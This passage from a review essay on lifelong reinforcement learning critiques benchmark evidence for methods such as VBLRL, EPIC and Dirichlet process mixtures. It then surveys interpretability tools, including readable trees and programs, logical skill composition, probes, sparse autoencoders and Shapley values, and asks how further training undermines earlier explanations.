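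Tuning affected the results of the same test. In the five environments with positive scores, the best of six values of λ gave a final reward 11% to 29% higher than the worst. Zhang and colleagues also chose the best of four memory sizes for EPICG in each environment, but kept each competing method at the settings from its original paper. Those settings may work poorly for 1,000 tasks. VBLRL's, for example, came from experiments with 20 to 40 tasks.

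Fu and colleagues needed about 96 hours to run VBLRL on 20 hopper tasks. At that rate, 1,000 tasks would take 200 days, so Zhang and colleagues probably gave VBLRL much less experience or planning on each task. They do not state how much it received, which is an important omission because their experiments are the closest thing to an independent replication of VBLRL.

The graphs plot reward against the number of tasks rather than the number of steps, so they don't show which method uses experience most efficiently. EPICG-SAC, for example, learned faster than EPICG by this measure, but it also trains further on every new task.

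The ablations described earlier are more informative about EPIC itself. They support using a KL penalty and a moderate memory, although Zhang and colleagues show the results only as curves, and show the effect of memory size in only three environments. None of the ablations compares EPIC with an ordinary network that has a similar penalty and memory.

### A mixture model against four neural methods

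Wang and colleagues use a Dirichlet process mixture that keeps a separate network for each cluster of tasks. In their comparison, agents learned 50 tasks in a row in each of three settings: moving a point to a goal in a square, moving a two-joint arm to a target, and making a hopper run at a required speed. The goals, targets and speeds changed at random. The table gives the average return over 200 learning episodes per task.

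| Method | Point | Arm | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −31.7 | −8.6 | −4.6 |
| Replay with reservoir sampling | −28.8 | −4.2 | −4.7 |
| Policy consolidation | −22.0 | −9.2 | −4.4 |
| Progressive networks | −15.5 | −4.3 | −2.6 |
| Dirichlet process mixture | −1.2 | −2.6 | 0.1 |

Policy consolidation discourages the current policy from moving too far from its past versions. The mixture did best in all three settings. In the first, it came close to the best possible return after about 20 episodes, while the others needed well over 100. These scores measure how fast the agents learned new tasks, not how well they remembered old ones.

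The mixture had the advantage of starting each cluster from weights already trained on a variety of tasks. But when Wang and colleagues removed this pretraining, the mixture still did much better than learning from scratch, so pretraining cannot explain the whole result.

The first setting was also unfavourable to replay. The agent could observe its own position but not the goal, so its stored experience contained contradictory rewards. An agent with several networks can avoid the conflict by using different networks for different goals.

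### Test tasks that suit the methods

VBLRL and EPIC both assume that tasks come from a fixed distribution, and most of these tests are designed that way. In Zhang and colleagues' additional environments, the swimmer and the humanoid must move in a random direction, and the ant goes forwards or backwards with equal probability. In others, the weight of a cart or the power of a spacecraft's engines comes from a fixed range or a mixture of bell curves.

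New tasks from such a distribution soon resemble old ones. After 20 random draws of gravity, the next value differs from the nearest earlier one by about 2.5% of normal gravity on average, and after 2,000 draws by about 0.025%. Combinations of body parts repeat less because several numbers change at once, but they stay within the same limits. A high score on the next task therefore shows that the agent can interpolate across small gaps between familiar conditions, which is useful but much easier than coping with a new kind of floor.

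Such a stream is also a weak test of forgetting, because the ant is unlikely to forget how to walk backwards when half its tasks require it. Zhang and colleagues write that EPIC handles catastrophic forgetting, but they judge it by how quickly it earns reward on new tasks. In this kind of stream, a shared policy that does well on new tasks will probably do well on old ones too. A long run of similar tasks would be a harder test, such as six months in which a warehouse ships only heavy boxes.

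### Streams that change in other ways

*A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reported that a lack of benchmarks made it hard to compare lifelong methods directly. Newer experiments use more varied streams of tasks, but they have not shown how VBLRL and EPIC would perform on those streams.

*How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (Nath, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences that mix families of tasks with different kinds of observations. One sequence consists of decision-tree problems and another of small grid worlds. For each task, the paper's method, AMSC, stores a mask that switches off some weights of a fixed network. On a new task, AMSC compares the states, actions and rewards it encounters with those of earlier tasks, and reuses the masks of the most similar tasks.

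Performance over the course of training was scored from 0 to 1. AMSC scored 0.94 on the decision trees and 0.73 on the grid worlds, with no forgetting, while learning from scratch scored 0.22 and 0.23. One form of replay did slightly better on the decision trees, at 0.96, but had a forgetting score of 0.54. On the grid worlds, two other methods that reuse old policies had negative forward transfer, so old knowledge can evidently do harm when the tasks are less alike.

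AMSC can have this problem too. It ranks old tasks by relative similarity, so it always selects at least one, even if none is relevant. The masks of the selected tasks then receive at least half the total weight. A Dirichlet process mixture, by contrast, reserves some probability for a new kind of task. Nath and colleagues did not compare AMSC with the mixture, VBLRL or EPIC.

*Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) uses a test closer to the warehouse, in which simulated robots go through five levels of friction twice, so the changes follow a cycle instead of being independent draws. Its method, TeLAPA, kept old skills and recovered from changes better than agents that fine-tuned a single policy, although it did not always reach the highest peak performance. The paper calls this test a proof of concept, and it includes no Bayesian method for comparison.

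A change in the task distribution itself would be a harder test of a learned prior. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) trains an agent on one distribution of tasks and then switches to another. It measures the transfer gap, which is the drop in success rate from the end of the first distribution to the start of the second. An agent that falls from 0.9 to 0.6, for example, has a gap of 0.3. The finding in the title suggests that training on many different tasks early on may not prepare an agent for repeated changes of distribution.

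### Why winning does not confirm a theorem

VBLRL and EPICG do not meet the conditions of the theorems that motivated them, as explained earlier, so their results could not directly confirm those theorems. But a good score would prove little even for a method that met every condition. EPIC's bound is so loose after 2,000 tasks that it would hold whether EPIC outperformed every other method or did clearly worse.

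Experiments can test whether a theorem's assumptions hold for a particular stream of tasks and whether the quantity in the theorem explains the results, though a valid proof doesn't need experimental support. For EPIC, this would mean measuring the gap between training loss and expected loss as tasks accumulate, but Zhang and colleagues plot only reward. For VBLRL, it would mean giving the agent better and worse priors and measuring how much data it needs with each. Fu and colleagues do this for a coin, but not for their simulated robots.

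A method can also succeed when its model of the tasks is wrong. Wang and colleagues' mixture model divided the 50 navigation tasks into four clusters, although the goals were scattered at random over the square. The method still benefited from having several networks to start from.

Scaling up can further weaken the connection between theory and method. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) describes a faster version of hidden-parameter models that fixes the weights of its Bayesian network on new tasks and optimises only the task's own parameters. The paper argues that this removes the truly Bayesian features of the approach. If such a version scores best on a benchmark, the result is evidence for the shortcut as much as for the original model.

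One could test whether the statistical part helps by giving a Bayesian network and an ordinary one the same planner, stored data and tuning budget. Both would first train on gravity between 0.5 and 1.5 times normal, then face gravity around twice normal. If the Bayesian agent led at first but lost its lead after the change, its advantage would probably depend on the distribution staying fixed. If it kept its lead, a buyer would have some reason to expect the benefit to last when the warehouse changes.

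## What can a person read from either kind of learner?

An owner who cannot get a useful bound on a robot's deliveries may still want a robot that an engineer can inspect. Statistical models seem easier to inspect, although a number with a familiar name can still mislead its reader, and researchers have made some neural policies readable. Lifelong learning makes both kinds of learner harder to interpret, because further training can make an earlier explanation wrong.

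### What people mean by "interpretable"

Zachary Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) points out that "interpretability" covers several properties. One is simulatability, the ability of a person to work through the whole model and arrive at its output. Another is that each part of the model has its own meaning. A decision tree with three questions about load and friction has both properties. A tree with 5,000 questions still has meaningful parts, but it is too large for a person to work through. Lipton distinguishes both properties from explanations produced after a decision, such as a heat map of the pixels that influenced it.

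Cynthia Rudin argued in 2018 that people should not rely on after-the-fact explanations for high-stakes decisions, because a simple explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere. If a short rule agrees with the robot's network on 95% of its decisions, it differs from the network on about 500 decisions in a shift of 10,000, and the reader can't tell which.

Much about readable policies in reinforcement learning was still unsettled in 2024, when *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) announced a workshop on them. Its open questions included what an interpretable policy is, how to compare a tree with a program, and when to train a readable policy directly instead of training it to imitate a network. Kohler and colleagues note that researchers elsewhere in machine learning measure simulatability by the time a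 person needs to compute a model's output, but they knew of no such work on reinforcement learning. They also point out that a readable policy needs readable inputs. A tree can be clear if it tests for objects in a video game, but not if it tests single pixels.

Researchers can test a readable model by showing it to people. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that 34 participants rated decision trees as easier to simulate, quicker to validate and more interpretable than neural networks. Such ratings partly measure how clear a model seems, and a person can feel sure of a model and still predict it wrongly. A stricter test would give the warehouse supervisor the model, a load and a floor, and compare the supervisor's prediction with what the robot does. Someone would have to repeat the test after a lifelong learner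 updates.

### Hidden parameters that the data cannot separate

Suppose the robot pushes a box across the floor and estimates two hidden parameters from the result, the box's mass m and the friction μ. If it pushes with force F, and we round gravity to 10, the acceleration is

F/m − 10μ

The robot pushes with 120 newtons, and the box accelerates at 2 m/s². A 20 kg box with a friction coefficient of 0.4 fits this result, since the push contributes 6 m/s² and friction subtracts 4. So does a 30 kg box with a coefficient of 0.2, since the push contributes 4 and friction subtracts 2. If the robot has to slow down when the coefficient falls below 0.3, it should slow down for the second box but not the first. No amount of data at that force can distinguish the two boxes. Statisticians call such parameters non-identifiable, because different values produce the same behaviour.

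An exact posterior would show the problem as a wide range of possible pairs. An approximation that treats the two parameters as independent, as many Bayesian neural networks do with their weights, tends to hide the problem by settling near one pair and giving a narrow range for each parameter.

Pushing harder distinguishes the two cases, because at 240 newtons the first box accelerates at 8 m/s² and the second at 6 m/s². A scale at the loading bay would also distinguish them. But a robot that has learned its job well may always push with about the same force, so it may collect less evidence about what its parameters mean as it improves.

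The problem is worse when the model also has to learn how its parameters affect the robot. In the hidden-parameter model of Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, each factor contributes a weight times a learned function. Reversing the signs of both changes no prediction, so the sign of a weight has no meaning by itself. Factors can also mix, because

w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ = ½(w₂ + w₃)(f₂ + f₃) + ½(w₂ − w₃)(f₂ − f₃)

A model with one factor for load and one for friction can make the same predictions as a model whose factors are blends of the two. The on/off switches in the model rule out some blends, but an engineer still has to find out what each weight stands for, for instance by adding a 5 kg load and seeing which weight changes.

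Such a label is valid only while the learned functions stay the same. If the robot retrains them on a larger batch of data, a weight of 0.5 may stand for a different load than it did last month, and a chart of the weight over the year would then show a change even if the loads had stayed the same. An equation in kilograms avoids this problem, but it can be wrong in other ways, as it is when the floor slopes.

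The weights of a neural network have little of this meaning. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, leaves the output unchanged, so a layer of 100 units can be rearranged in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways without changing the network's behaviour. A person therefore can't learn anything about the floor from the mean of a single weight in VBLRL. They can still see how much the outputs of its sampled networks differ, which shows that the robot is uncertain but not why.

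### Clusters that multiply without a reason

A cluster label seems easier to use. If the model groups today with 15 earlier days with barrels, the supervisor can look up what went wrong on those days. People also want to know how many kinds of task there are, but Dirichlet process mixtures can get this number wrong no matter how much data they receive.

Jeffrey Miller and Matthew Harrison proved this in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2013). All their data come from a single bell curve, so the correct number of clusters is one, and the model is given the correct shape and width for its clusters. The probability it assigns to one cluster still goes to zero as the amount of data grows.

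A short calculation shows how this can happen. Take n days, all of the same kind.

1. The prior probability of a particular grouping is proportional to α for each cluster, times (size − 1)! for each cluster. All days together therefore get α(n − 1)!, while putting one particular day in a cluster of its own gets α²(n − 2)!.
2. There are n days that could be the odd one out. Together these groupings are αn/(n − 1) times as probable as a single cluster, which is close to α however large n becomes.
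3. The data do not reduce this ratio. Some days fit a fresh cluster better than the big one and others fit it worse. With many days, the ratio of the two probabilities averages 1, because averaging q/p over data drawn from p always gives 1.

With α = 1, the model therefore gives "one odd day" about the same probability as "no odd day", so the probability of one cluster cannot exceed 50%. Splitting off pairs of days adds α/2 to the odds against one cluster, groups of three add α/3, and so on. Groups of up to ten days are enough to limit the probability of one cluster to about 25%. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so this probability approaches zero as the number of days grows.

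The extra clusters may be small, and they need not harm the robot's predictions. The theorem is a problem only for a reader who takes the number of clusters to be the true number of kinds of floor in the warehouse. If a report lists four kinds of floor, with 180, 95, 3 and 1 days, the last two may not be real kinds, although a new kind of floor would also start as a small cluster.

A wrong assumption about the shape of clusters can add spurious clusters, like the four that Wang, Chen and Dong's model produced from randomly scattered goals. Labels can also change as evidence arrives. If a cluster splits between March and June, days that the supervisor filed under one name will then belong to two groups, so anyone who acts on the labels needs a record of which version of the model produced them.

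### Policies written as programs and trees

Neural methods can produce readable policies if the network is used only as a teacher. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to drive a simulated racing car and then searched for a short program that imitates it. An engineer first writes a sketch that limits the search to programs of a certain form, in this case if-then rules that choose among simple feedback controllers.

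One resulting program for acceleration uses two of the 29 available sensors. If the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, the program sets a target engine speed of 0.44. Otherwise, it sets a target of 0.40. It then adds three terms: 3.97 times the current error, 0.01 times the sum of the last five errors, and 48.79 times the latest drop in engine speed.

Anyone can work through this by hand, but it is not obvious why the program has the rule about the centre line. The rule covers only a thousandth of the position sensor's range, which runs from −1 to 1. On the easier of two tracks, programs without any if-then rules were 0.04 seconds slower per lap, so the most noticeable line of a program may matter very little.

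The program was readable but slower than the network, taking 13% longer per lap on the easier track and 45% longer on the harder one. But it coped better with change. The network crashed on all four tracks it had not trained on, whereas the programs completed them all. When the two crucial sensors failed half the time on the easier track, the network crashed after 21 metres, while the program drove 1,976 metres. The comparison involves one type of network trained on a single track, so it does not show that programs generally transfer better.

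*Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (Akrour, Tateo and Peters, 2020) explains that a simple policy cannot imitate a complex one perfectly, and that each mistake leads to situations where the copy is even worse. The loss can grow with the square of the task's length. In a 200-step episode worth 200 points, a tree that disagrees with the network in only 0.1% of the situations the network encounters could lose up to 0.001 × 200² = 40 points.

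Verma and colleagues reduced this problem by letting the program drive and recording what the network would have done in the same situations. Without this step, twelve hours of searching found no program that could finish the race. VIPER, introduced by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), trains decision trees in a similar way. It also uses the network's value estimates to focus training on situations where a wrong action does more harm. The trees performed as well as the networks they imitated at balancing a pole on a cart and playing versions of Pong. Kohler and colleagues warn that imitating a network often produces trees with too many branches for a person to understand.

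The alternative is to train the readable policy itself. Paleja and colleagues use trees in which each branching point compares one input with a threshold, and each leaf, or end point, computes the action from a few inputs. Such all-or-nothing choices normally prevent gradient descent, because a tiny change in a weight has no effect on them. Their method makes these choices when computing an action but updates the weights using the gradient of a smooth version. A person can therefore read the same tree that was trained. These trees matched or outperformed the methods they were compared with, by up to 33% in driving tasks, and had 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than the neural networks.

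Akrour and colleagues instead build a policy from examples, which are states the robot has actually been in. Each rule has the form "if the state is close to this example, take this action", and a default action takes over when no example is close. Ten examples were enough for a four-legged robot to walk, although its state consists of 28 numbers. If the closeness scores add up to 4, the examples determine 80% of the action, and if they add up to 0.05, only about 5%. Over a robot's long life, an operator can use a low share as an alarm for unfamiliar situations. The share depends only on what the robot observes, so it might not drop if there were wax on the floor.

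### What a readable policy makes provable

Readable policies are also easier to check by proof. Suppose one leaf of a tree sets the wheel power to 0.5 + 0.05 × load. For loads from 5 to 20 kg, the power lies between 0.75 and 1.5. An engineer can repeat this calculation for every leaf that the robot could reach, so the work grows only in proportion to the tree's size. Paleja and colleagues give the example of a car that must never accelerate above a set limit when a person is within five metres.

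Verma and colleagues proved that when the engine speed has hardly changed over the last few readings, the program's acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. They also proved that the command always stays between −54.53 and 53.03, but concede that this bound is of little use in their simulator, which limits commands to a much narrower range. Their network had three layers of 600 units, too large for the verification tools of 2018 to handle in a reasonable time.

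These proofs are about actions, and a proof about outcomes also needs a model of the physics. VIPER's trees came with proofs about outcomes, including one that a tree never loses a simplified game of Pong and another that a tree keeps a pole stable. Both relied on known rules of motion. Such a proof would no longer hold if the real motion differed from the model, for example because a floor had been waxed.

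These proofs also stop applying after further training, because the policy has changed. With a small tree, an engineer can rerun the check in moments and compare the two versions line by line. A change from "friction below 0.3" to "friction below 0.2" is easy to notice and question. With imitation, the engineer first needs a new program that imitates the new network, and it may look nothing like the old one even if the robot behaves almost the same. The experiments above trained policies for one task at a time, so it is unclear whether trees and programs stay small over hundreds of tasks.

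### Skills combined by logic

A person may not need to read each of a robot's skills if it is clear how the robot combines them. Tasse, James and Rosman developed a method that makes this clear in *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition* (2022). It applies when tasks share the same physics and differ only in which goals earn the reward.

Suppose the warehouse has eight bays and the robot has learned three skills: delivering to bays on the left, to bays upstairs and to refrigerated bays. For each skill, it stores how valuable every bay would be as a destination. To combine two skills with "and", it takes the lower of the two values, and for "or" it takes the higher. For "not", it subtracts the value from the sum of the highest and lowest possible values. If today's orders go to the left-hand bays on the ground floor, the robot can act on "left and not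 upstairs" without further training. A supervisor can also read that expression as a description of the task.

If the three properties together distinguish all eight bays, the robot can use its three skills to express every possible set of bays, for a total of 256 tasks. In general, the number of skills an agent has to learn lies between the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals and the number of goals, so between 3 and 8 here. The lower limit holds because two skills can distinguish only four groups of bays. The upper limit holds because a skill the robot can't already express must separate some bays that all its earlier skills treated alike, and this can happen at most seven times with eight bays.

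This is one of the few lifelong methods with both a useful guarantee and a readable part. It also handles updates well, because learning a fourth skill doesn't change what "left and not upstairs" means. Both advantages depend on the physics staying the same. Waxing the floor would make the stored values wrong for every skill at once, but the expression would be just as readable. Someone also has to name the skills correctly. If all the bays on the left are also near the door, "left" may be the wrong name for what the robot learned.

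### Looking inside a trained network

Another approach is to keep the policy as a network and try to find out how it works. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and some pushes can't be undone. The agent has a recurrent network but no separate model of the world, and nobody programmed it to plan.

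Researchers looked for plans in the agent's memory with linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, a probe used the memory's 32 numbers for that square to predict whether a box would later leave the square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the agent must have already worked out much of the answer.

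The predictions look like routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent drops a route that turns out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues then altered the memory along the directions that the probes had found. This made the agent form and carry out different plans, which is much better evidence than the arrows alone.

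This step matters because a network can contain information it does not use, as the untrained networks of Mikulik and colleagues did. A similar study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), found that most probes predicted well, but only the probe for box directions could be used to change the agent's memory in a way that strongly affected its actions. The probe for the agent's own movements had a mild effect, and most others had little.

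Sokoban is much simpler than a real warehouse. The board has 64 squares and the rules never change. The researchers also knew which concepts to look for. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most successful explanations of this kind come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) found relatively little such work on robots.

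To interpret a language model, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. They hope that each feature has a meaning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used one to study a 1.5-billion-parameter model as it learned mathematics by reinforcement learning.

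The model's score for answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5% to 17.5%, but the number of correct answers in any format rose much less. The features help explain the difference. Only about ten changed substantially, and those that grew stronger mostly concerned layout, such as the start of a new step. When Du and colleagues added these features to the original model's activity, its score rose to 19.2% without any reinforcement learning. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the model had become much better at mathematics.

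The account is incomplete. After another 2,000 training steps, correct answers in any format did rise, from 30% to 41%. Du and colleagues found a few features that the model needs for arithmetic. Removing them greatly reduced its accuracy, but adding them to the original model recovered only a small part of the gain.

### Does the explanation survive the next update?

Training can change what a network's internal signals mean. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe each feature as an arrow in the space of a layer's activity. Further training can turn the arrow or shorten it. They measure how clearly a layer represents feature i by

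C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i · φ_j)²

where φ_i is the feature's arrow and the sum runs over all features. Two arrows of length 1 at right angles both have C = 1. If training turns one until the angle is 60 degrees, both values fall to 0.8. If the same arrow then shrinks to half its length, its own value falls to 0.5.

A feature can also stay clear while later layers misread it. A later layer reads the feature along a fixed direction, so if the feature's direction turns by 60 degrees, the reading falls to half. Realigning the later layer repairs this kind of loss, but later layers cannot recover what an earlier layer no longer represents clearly.

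An engineer's probe is the same kind of reader. Suppose it correctly gave a friction of 0.4 before the robot's latest training and gives 0.2 afterwards. The floor may not have changed, and the robot may still represent the floor's friction accurately. To check whether it does, the engineer has to refit the probe on data from days when someone measured the friction independently.

In Masip and colleagues' simplified model, old features are safest when the new task does not use them, although weight decay can still make them fade. Features are damaged most when the two tasks use them in opposite ways. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026), another study of how networks retain features, gives each task its own set of features and acknowledges that this under-represents tasks that share them. Loads and floors share nearly everything, so the warehouse is closer to the difficult case.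 Masip and colleagues also tracked features while training an image classifier, but neither study involves reinforcement learning.

Du and colleagues track features through training with a single autoencoder, trained on activity from all 13 versions of the model together. If each version had its own autoencoder, feature 500 in one would be unrelated to feature 500 in the next. Sharing one makes the versions comparable, but only after activity from all of them has been collected. A robot that keeps learning will produce activity that the autoencoder was not trained on, and training a new one would renumber the features.

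*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) tested whether an explanation can stay up to date while the agent learns. Shapley values come from game theory and divide the credit for a decision among its inputs. Suppose the robot brakes with probability 0.9 when it has the values of both load and friction, 0.4 with only the load, 0.6 with only the friction, and 0.3 with neither. Including the load value raises the probability by 0.1 if it comes first and by 0.3 if it comes second, so the load's share is the average, 0.2. Friction's share is 0.4, and the two shares add up to 0.6, the full difference between 0.9 and 0.3.

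With 30 inputs there are about a billion combinations, so Beechey and Şimşek train extra networks to estimate the shares. In a small code-breaking game, they updated these networks alongside the agent. With one or two network updates per agent update, the error rose sharply just when the agent's return was improving fastest, which is when an operator would most want an explanation. With 10 or 50, the error stayed fairly low. The game was small enough to calculate the exact shares, which is impossible for most real robots. Beechey and Şimşek did not test whether the explanations help people.

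Shapley values can also change when the policy's weights are frozen. To work out what the robot would do without knowing the load, the method averages over the loads the robot usually carries. If the warehouse starts shipping mostly heavy boxes, the same action in the same situation gets a different explanation.

Language models can also learn to describe their own behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to do this, then changed their behaviour with further training on other material. Their explanations changed too, and matched the new behaviour better than the old, although the models had been shown no explanations of the new behaviour. This is encouraging, but an explanation can match the new behaviour better than the old and still be inaccurate. There is also no reason to expect the same from a robot's control network, which produces no language.

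### Guarantees and readable parts compared

Each entry below includes the condition on which it depends.

| Method family | Performance guarantee | Readable parts |
|---|---|---|
| EWC, replay and other networks with shared weights | A limit on forgetting, if someone measures the KL divergence on the old task and its physics has not changed | None without further analysis |
| Progressive networks and PackNet | Old action probabilities stay the same, if the task label is right; the return is safe only while the task is unchanged | Which weights serve which task, but not what they do |
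| LPG-FTW | The shared ingredients settle, if tasks are independent draws from one distribution | Each task's recipe, if someone can say what the ingredients do |
| Hidden-parameter models | Estimates are right on average over tasks, if the prior is right | Quantities such as load and friction, if the data can separate them and their equations stay fixed |
| Dirichlet process mixtures with neural networks | None | Which past tasks resemble today's, if the cluster model fits; the number of clusters is unreliable |
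| A few kinds of task with a known gap | Near-optimal in all but a limited number of steps, if tasks last long enough | Which kind of task the agent faces, if it is a known kind |
| Lifelong-LSVI and UCBlvd | Average regret shrinks in any task order, if the physics is fixed and the linear model is right | The weight of each feature, if an engineer chose features with a clear meaning |
| VBLRL | None for the neural version | How far the sampled networks disagree, if this tracks their real errors |
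| EPIC | A limit on average loss over past tasks, if policy probabilities have a positive minimum, which excludes the Gaussian version | None without further analysis |
| Meta-trained recurrent networks | Bayes-optimal on average, if training succeeds completely and tasks come from the training distribution | A decoded belief or plan, if changing it changes the agent's actions |
| Programs and trees | Limits on actions for a stated range of inputs; limits on outcomes only with a correct model of the physics | The whole policy, if it is short and its inputs have a clear meaning |
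| Skills combined by logic | Limits on how many skills the agent must learn, if only the goals change | The expression for each task, if the skills have the right names |
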